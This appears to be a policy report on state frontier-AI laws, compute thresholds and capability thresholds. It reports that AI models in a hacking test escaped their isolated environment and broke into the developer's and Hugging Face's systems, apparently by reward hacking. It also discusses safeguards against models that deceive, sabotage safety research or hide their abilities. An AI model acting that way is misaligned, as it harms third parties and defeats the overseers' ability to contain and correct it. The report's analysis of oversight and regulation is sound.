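California's SB 53 covers only developers, but the state's vetoed earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on the companies that supply computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. Suppliers know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so they could have checked a developer's figure for the computing power it used.

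California's best protection against a false count of a model's compute is probably its whistleblower section, since a company's own staff know how much compute the model took. In the version of the law on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 53*, a developer may not punish staff who report a violation of the act to the attorney general. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

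SB 53's new whistleblower section protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who ran the training cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

**New York** adds a registration requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people who will answer official questions. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. The state has not named the companies that must register by 1 January 2027, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

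The act gives the office no grounds for refusal, so the requirement works more like Seveso's notification than a licence. The office must publish the list of companies that have filed, so a journalist or a rival can see who is missing. West Fertilizer's regulators had no such list for ammonium nitrate.

The fee may also help identify developers that haven't registered, because large developers share the cost of running the office. If the office cost $10 million a year and four companies split that equally, each would pay $2.5 million, and a fifth would cut each share to $2 million. Every registered company therefore has a small reason to point out a rival that hasn't registered.

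However, the register doesn't include smaller frontier developers or companies that believe they are under 10^26, so a company's absence doesn't prove that it failed to file. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes it subject to the filing requirement. The attorney general could seek a larger penalty if the company fails to transmit a required document.

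**Illinois** has a register like New York's and also requires audits. From January 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes or copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

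Illinois requires an outside audit even when nothing has gone wrong, which is stricter than anything in the chemical rules of the preceding sections. OSHA lets employers audit their process safety programmes with their own staff, and EPA requires outside audits only after an accident.

A company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold won't hire an auditor, because the act requires only large frontier developers to do so. The auditor must check whether the company follows its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate or test the model. BP's box-ticking at its Texas City refinery could have passed such an audit. However, the act also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, which encourages auditors to look beyond the paperwork.

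State officials will see less than the auditor does, because the act gives them only a redacted report, even on request. This is odd, since they are the ones who would have to respond to a bad finding.

Illinois may also be requiring audits too early. An earlier California State Assembly analysis explains that California's bill had delayed audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois will need qualified auditors two years sooner, and no developer may have a stake in them.

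### Enforcement and early assessments

California's attorney general has been able to sue under the law since January 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of incidents, which will be the first official evidence of how the law is working. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which matters because the threshold rests on a number only the company knows. The legislature would have to make any change.

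New York is still staffing the office that will run the register, which got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). At the time, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and can consider extra reporting and publication requirements. A kill switch is not a reporting or publication requirement, so it would probably need a new law. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

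Two think tanks have assessed the laws, and both broadly approve. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. OSHA followed the same reasoning in 1992 when it referred to engineering codes instead of copying them out. But those codes contained specific numbers, such as the 3% pressure limit in the Toledo dispute, while AI developers mostly have documents they wrote themselves.

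The Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may be too late if they wait, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check. According to the report, California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents, and it must prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The report also describes California as still deciding which companies the policies should cover.

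That reasoning is sound up to a point, but the laws provide little verification. None of the three gives officials the power to test a model, and California's and New York's don't require anyone else to test one either. An earlier paper from June, Carnegie Endowment (2025), suggested the more thorough alternative of regulating the company as a whole, as American regulators do with banks and insurers, because rules tied to a model's characteristics go out of date quickly. New York's choice of a financial regulator and its fees are a small step in that direction.

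### Federal proposals

Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives and an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026. Most of the outline goes well beyond what the states require, though Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

| Amodei's proposal | Nearest duty in the state laws | Nearest chemical rule |
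|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Seveso safety report |
| Outside testing of models | The company says how far outsiders took part; Illinois audits compliance | EPA's outside audits after an accident |
| Evaluators inside the labs | None | British specialists spending 80 to 150 days a year on each refinery |
| Government power to block risky training | None | Seveso authorities' power to prohibit a site's operation |
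| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | None | Official conclusions before a new upper-tier site opens |

Almost every item in the outline has a precedent in chemical safety, so it is less radical than it sounds. The most unusual item is the three-month waiting period. It would apply to internal use, where the EU's powers are least certain, and would give evaluators time to examine a model before the company uses it to develop a successor. Without enough evaluators to use that time, the wait would only delay the company.

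The drafters of the state laws prepared for federal legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office may each accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York also requires a copy of every federal report. Illinois will let a developer comply through federal rules only if those rules also require independent audits roughly equivalent to its own. A federal law without audits would therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in force unless Congress overrode the state laws, as it can. California's SB 53 already provides that it gives way to any federal law that does so.

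### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, Axios reported in December 2026. Critics of AI regulation usually worry about the version in which leading companies ask for expensive rules because they can afford them and newcomers can't.

The charge has some basis. A duty to test, report and host evaluators is largely a fixed cost, and a government that can block training could use that power against a challenger, with advice from the established companies' experts. The California legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so requiring everyone to publish them costs those developers little. Few people understand these models, and they change jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers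 has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

One reply is that a federal law could avoid much of this problem by keeping the revenue threshold. Companies with revenue below $500 million would have almost nothing to do, so the rules could hardly be a barrier to entry. The threshold therefore protects rather well against regulatory capture, though it looks backwards as a measure of risk. Lowering it to cover dangerous start-ups would strengthen Sacks's case.

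It would also be strange for a leading company to request the waiting period if it only wanted to protect its lead, because the wait would hold back whoever has the strongest model and let rivals catch up. This argument is weaker if foreign companies, which might not have to wait, are close behind. The power to block training could also be abused, even if the people proposing it are sincere.

The fertiliser industry used its influence to keep OSHA's retail exemption wide, and opponents of SB 53 got its audits removed and its threshold raised fivefold. If that pattern holds, a federal law is more likely to end up too weak than too burdensome for newcomers.

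Placing officials inside the labs as evaluators creates a narrower form of the problem, because an official who works for months beside a company's engineers depends on them for explanations and may hope to work there. Congress could reduce the risk by moving evaluators between companies every year or so, paying them enough to stay in government, and barring them for a time from joining a company they have inspected.

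## Capable models trained below the compute thresholds

The three state laws apply only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also gave the models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said that outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

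IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish discussed what this meant for regulation the same day. He said that some of the models had taken considerably fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The totals include the training that follows a model's first main run, according to a Twitter clarification relayed on the LessWrong forum in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

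Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, guesses that Anthropic's strongest public models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer in California, so the law probably still covers Anthropic. But the state requires transparency reports only for new models above the threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were below it.

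### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

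The models were apparently cheating by searching the internet for answers to the test instead of solving it, which OpenAI's technical report calls reward hacking, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (鲍, in *OpenAI发布技术报告*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's strongest commercial model, also took part, without its standard safeguards. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

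California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, ties every kind of reportable incident to a frontier model. Three of the four definitions mention a frontier model directly, and the fourth covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk from a frontier model. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the act's threshold, helped somebody kill 60 people, its developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the incident.

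McCandlish could therefore be right about the Hugging Face incident, but only if both models were trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. If either used more, a frontier model was involved and the compute threshold was not the obstacle. McCandlish credited the point to a Californian review and acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. OpenAI described the research model as highly capable and internal-only, but that doesn't establish whether it exceeded the threshold, since Anthropic has just shown that a highly capable model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

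Even if the models had been above the threshold, the incident might not have been reportable. With no reports of deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, only the law's deception category could apply, and that excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a test environment is not deception. A regulator could reply that the models were deceptive if they hid what they were doing, and that a hacking test isn't designed to provoke an escape. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have settled this dispute. To make such incidents reportable, California would also have to change its definition of an incident.

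Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks settling for the narrower SB 53 was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Why the same ability takes less computation each year

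Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. For example, they choose training text more carefully or design models that use only some of their parameters for each word. Researchers call these gains algorithmic efficiency and measure them by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most AI tests become too easy within months or years, so models from different years have rarely taken the same ones. The researchers put the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models on one scale to compare models that have no tests in common.

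The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The third column assumes 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed. The last column assumes that efficiency improves only threefold a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold gains | Time on 10,000 chips | Operations needed, threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 289 days | 10^26 |
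| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 32 hours | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After one year at the sixfold rate, a company could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations and have no duties under the state laws. After two years, such a model would also be well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about 14 months before Anthropic's disclosure, so a model that needed 10^26 operations at the signing would have needed about 1.2 × 10^25 by the disclosure.

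These figures depend on the rate staying constant, but it could slow as the easy improvements run out or, as McCandlish expects, speed up as AI does more of the research. They also depend on the developer knowing the best current methods, and a small company may be a year or more behind. The least certain assumption is that an average over many tests also holds for a dangerous skill. The compute needed to answer biology questions competently might fall much faster or slower than the compute needed to carry out a long cyberattack.

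Reinforcement learning has probably contributed to the gains. After pretraining a model to predict text, a developer has it attempt tasks, uses software or another model to score the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The EU and the states both count the computing operations used for reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, but each of those operations may add more ability than another operation of pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, around the time leading labs turned to reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the change, because the labs changed other things in the same period.

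Distillation and synthetic data also lower the count, because much of the computation behind a small model's ability took place during a larger model's training. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and uses it to teach a second model that takes 2 × 10^25. The company is a frontier developer because of the first model, but it can sell the second without a transparency report, and incidents involving only the second fall outside the reporting rules.

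A firm that trains its model on the outputs of another company's model benefits more from the compute threshold. It has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations, so it isn't a frontier developer, however capable its model becomes.

### Staying under a threshold on purpose

A model trained with a fifth of the operations is just as dangerous if it has the same abilities, whether its developer wanted to save money or avoid the law. By contrast, a cold-storage warehouse becomes less dangerous when it cuts the ammonia it holds from 12,000 pounds to 5,000. A regulator who sees only the compute figure cannot tell whether a developer was being efficient or gaming the threshold. That depends on whether the developer would have done the same thing if no law had mentioned 10^26 operations.

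Some methods have a better innocent explanation than others.

| Method | Ordinary reason for it | What would suggest avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms or data | Training costs less | Nothing, because this is honest efficiency |
| Two companies each do part of the training | One builds on the other's published model | They planned the split together, or the first company gets the result |
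| Several specialised models behind one product | Each is cheaper to run | They share staff, data and a release date, and each is just under the threshold |
| Leaving synthetic data out of the total | The law doesn't clearly require counting it | The company counts it in its own budget |
| Distilling from a larger model | Small models are cheaper and faster | The company sells only small models and keeps the large one out of scope |
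| Stopping just under the threshold | The money ran out | The plan was always 9.9 × 10^25 |

A developer can't stay below the state laws' compute thresholds just by splitting a model's training into stages, because the laws add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Splitting the training between companies can keep each of them below the threshold. If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated firm adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, but neither firm is a frontier developer in California or New York because those states count only the compute each firm uses itself. PSM similarly doesn't cover two ammonia systems in separate buildings if each is below its threshold, even when their combined amount is above it.

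Using several models is probably harder to police. A company could train one model for programming and another for science, with 8 × 10^25 operations each, and use a small program to send each question to the right one. Customers would see a single product that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train. The state laws count operations per model and have nothing like Seveso's summation rule. Merging the two models' parameters into one model would be riskier for the company, at least in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines count the training of both.

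There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has used one of these methods to avoid a threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI companies keep their training compute secret from competitors, and without the figures nobody can check whether models bunch just below 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure isn't enough for this check, because it gives a ceiling for most of the company's 2026 models instead of a figure for each.

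Anthropic appears to have used less compute for efficiency, not to avoid the threshold. Saving compute is valuable regardless of the law, McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and the company has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models. A company that already has one model above 10^26 gains little by keeping the next one below, since it must publish a framework anyway.

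The motive to avoid the threshold is much stronger for a company with revenue above $500 million that has not yet trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its first such model would make it subject to the framework requirement, registration fees in two states and, from 2028, the Illinois audits. If it plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, cutting the run by a tenth would avoid all of these and barely reduce the model's performance. Regulators looking for deliberate avoidance should start with companies in this position.

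### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic can't check this without their figures.

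The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would catch start-ups. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue as clear and narrow, though it finds room to improve the definition. Forecasts of the number of models give the objection some support. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from April 2025, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure, and if outsiders have also overestimated other companies' training compute, both ranges are too high.

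The objection is weak against Anthropic's proposal, because the lower threshold would apply only to large developers and the revenue test already exempts most start-ups. A start-up would be covered if its affiliates' revenue took it over $500 million, for example after a big company bought control of it, but it could then afford the compliance staff. The objection is stronger against a 10^25 threshold for everyone. Even then, a smaller developer would only have to provide basic facts about each model, report incidents and give whistleblowers some protection.

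The extra work for large developers also looks modest. A company that sells a model in the EU must already notify the Commission and assess the model's risks if training used more than 10^25 operations. It could reuse most of that work in California.

A better objection to lowering the threshold is that the effect wouldn't last. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers could train models with the same ability below a threshold ten times lower after about 15 months. If it improves threefold a year, that would take about 25 months. Legislatures take roughly that long to pass a law and bring it into force.

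### Thresholds that move

SB 53's procedure for staying current is weak because the legislature can ignore the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace with training techniques. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which was vetoed, would have gone further by letting a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, including a separate one for fine-tuned models. The bill's dollar amounts would have risen automatically with inflation, but the compute threshold would have changed only if the agency acted.

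Experts who want a moving threshold disagree about which way it should go. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of covered models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic wants to lower it. Companies keep using more compute, so more models pass any fixed threshold each year, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, which is a reason to lower it.

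Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. It should rise as the leading models grow if legislators are worried about abilities that no model has had before, and fall if they are worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen. But a threshold that falls sixfold a year would go from 10^26 to 10^23 operations in under four years. The EU starts to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23, so the law would soon cover many ordinary developers.

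Legislators could also tie the threshold to the leading models. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A stable number suits a regulator with a fixed staff. But under this rule, a model can drop out of scope because another company trained a larger one. If the largest run grows from 10^27 operations to 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is no longer covered.

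A relative rule also requires someone to know the size of the largest training run, which companies keep secret. And the most capable model may not be the one trained with the most compute, as Anthropic's figures suggest. The EU's legal test avoids this second problem because it compares capabilities directly.

### Thresholds on the developer

A rule can also apply to the company as a whole. Suppose a company trains ten models in a year with 5 × 10^25 operations each. It has used 5 × 10^26 in total, but has no frontier model under the definitions in all three state laws. A threshold on yearly compute or research spending would cover this company. PSM and Seveso III differ in a similar way, since PSM counts by process and Seveso III by site.

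A company-wide rule would deal with most of the avoidance methods in the table above. The compute a company uses for distillation, synthetic data or several small models would all count towards its total, however the company labels it. Splitting the work between unrelated companies would still help developers avoid the rule. The rule would also cover research models that are never sold. If it had been in force in July 2026, it would have covered OpenAI however much compute was used to train the models that broke into Hugging Face, though the state would still have needed a definition of an incident that included the break-in.

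Carnegie's researchers suggested regulating developers in this way, much as banks and insurers are regulated. A proposed California ballot measure would take a similar approach. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the state's fiscal adviser, it would create a California AI Safety Commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", defined by their research and development in the state and by their scale.

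A threshold based on a developer's spending or revenue would miss a small firm with one dangerous model. A company of 50 people that distils a capable model from somebody else's has low spending, little revenue and a modest compute bill, so it would escape a model threshold too. A developer threshold would also unnecessarily cover a large company with a harmless product, such as a video generator. Officials would have to decide which of the company's models to examine, whereas a threshold on the model settles that for them. A sensible law might cover both big developers and big models.

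*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November 2026, goes further. It proposes baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Standards for every company would remove the problem of capable models below the threshold, but they would also require testing thousands of harmless models unless the state decided which ones deserve more attention. To decide that, it would again need some kind of threshold.

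### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute is still the easiest way to decide which models to examine, and a developer knows how much it will use before there is a model to test. McCandlish calls compute an important foundation of AI development, and Kaplan describes it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute only to pick out models that might be risky. They would ask the developers of those models to notify them, then look more closely with tests and risk assessments. The test results would help decide which safeguards a model needs. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

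On this view, the right threshold depends on the duties that apply above it. If passing 10^25 means filling in a two-page form, a mistaken inclusion wastes a few hours of work and the threshold can be low. If it means yearly audits, every mistaken inclusion is expensive, and legislators will want a high threshold. The state laws use 10^26 for both their lightest and heaviest duties, and separate them by revenue. Legislators could require a simple notification at 10^24 or 10^25 and base the other duties on the results of capability tests.

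backslashN worries that international agreements to monitor large computing clusters will fail if frontier models need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities take. If Fable needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, Nesov reckons, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. These figures are a commenter's guesses, but if they are right, a developer would still need months on 10,000 chips, enough hardware to be noticed. By the sixfold estimate, the same training would take about seven weeks a year later.

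Regulators also need the power to act on capable models that fall below a compute threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model, but Californian officials can't. Giving California's Office of Emergency Services the right to examine one after a whistleblower's report or an escape like OpenAI's would do more to address efficient models than moving the threshold by a factor of ten.

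## Company capability thresholds and OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Before officials can act on a capable model that used little compute, someone must measure what it can do. Companies that build frontier models already do this under their own frameworks, which set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but each company still rates its own models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, as a basis for limits shared by all the leading companies.

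### From a test result to a safeguard

The table gives one threshold from each of three companies. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind rows describe the versions in force in 2025.

| Company | Threshold | Safeguards it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help somebody with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and filters that block dangerous answers | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" |
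| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | Protection against theft, and a safety case before release | An internal governance body |
| OpenAI ("High" in cybersecurity) | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Tighter security, protection against misuse, and protection against the model misbehaving during heavy internal use | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |

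Staff decide whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds by testing it, for example by having it attack a practice network, and judging the results, because the thresholds are not defined as test scores. Google DeepMind also sets an alert score below the threshold, so that it has time to prepare safeguards.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and expected later models to reach High soon. In February 2026 it treated another coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, although it said in the model's safety report that it had no "definitive evidence" of this. OpenAI's framework bars the release of a High model until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. Anthropic had taken a similar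 precaution in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold.

These thresholds concern the danger itself, so they avoid the worst errors of a proxy like compute. But the company controls far more of the process than a chemical firm does under Seveso III, where legislators choose the substances and tonnages and the operator only counts what it holds. An AI company writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides which safeguards are enough.

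### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

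OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if High cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

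The evidence on autonomy was thin. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently, because it assumed that the model had reached High in cybersecurity when it couldn't be sure, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy despite being unsure about that too, and so avoided the extra safeguards.

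California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so nobody outside the company has settled who was right. The case resembles the retail exemption at West, Texas, where an agency adopted a looser reading of a rule after it was written, except that here the company was interpreting its own rule.

The argument returned after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's level above High, if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

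In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) reports that Calvin and others said the models seemed to have met this definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating. It stopped all training and use of its research model the same day, which is roughly what a Critical rating would have required, but outsiders could not tell whether it was applying the rule.

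The models had reportedly worked independently for days, which also weakens OpenAI's February argument, at least for later models. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misbehaviour were, now that a model plainly had long-range autonomy.

### An outside check on the Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity when it launched the model in November 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version and published the results on 1 December.

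It used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this one as having no planted route in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table's figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

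| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

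This is much better evidence than a company's word, because the tester designed the test and didn't sell the model. The test still fell short of a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it also meant the test checked OpenAI's rating and not the protections that the rating triggers.

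AISI was also confirming a rating that OpenAI had already accepted. An outside check is most valuable when a company claims to be *below* a threshold, because that claim saves it money. The February dispute was over such a claim, and no comparable outside result on long-range autonomy settled it.

### How perplexity works

Perplexity is a number that comes out of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, testers take text that it has not seen and note the probabilities, p₁ to p_N, that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Then

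loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 + 1.39) / 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would have a loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.8. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

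The loss is also called log-perplexity, and OpenAI publishes that figure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods companies use to improve models only harness an intelligence that comes from this simpler process. The idea is plausible because good prediction takes understanding. Following a proof, for instance, helps in predicting its last line.

*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the published log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of test data, with some of the values matched to abilities that had appeared.

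| Log-perplexity | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Transform work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solve one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown; Pachocki expects abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

Log-perplexity has recently been falling about seven times as fast as before. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

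Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the measurement. The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, because newer models train more heavily on code. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) treats this as doubtful but possible.

### Pachocki's proposal

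Pachocki wants companies to share their perplexity figures and work out how to compare them. They would then agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One such milestone could be a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He fears that AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in pretraining as early as 2027, while monitoring methods improve more slowly.

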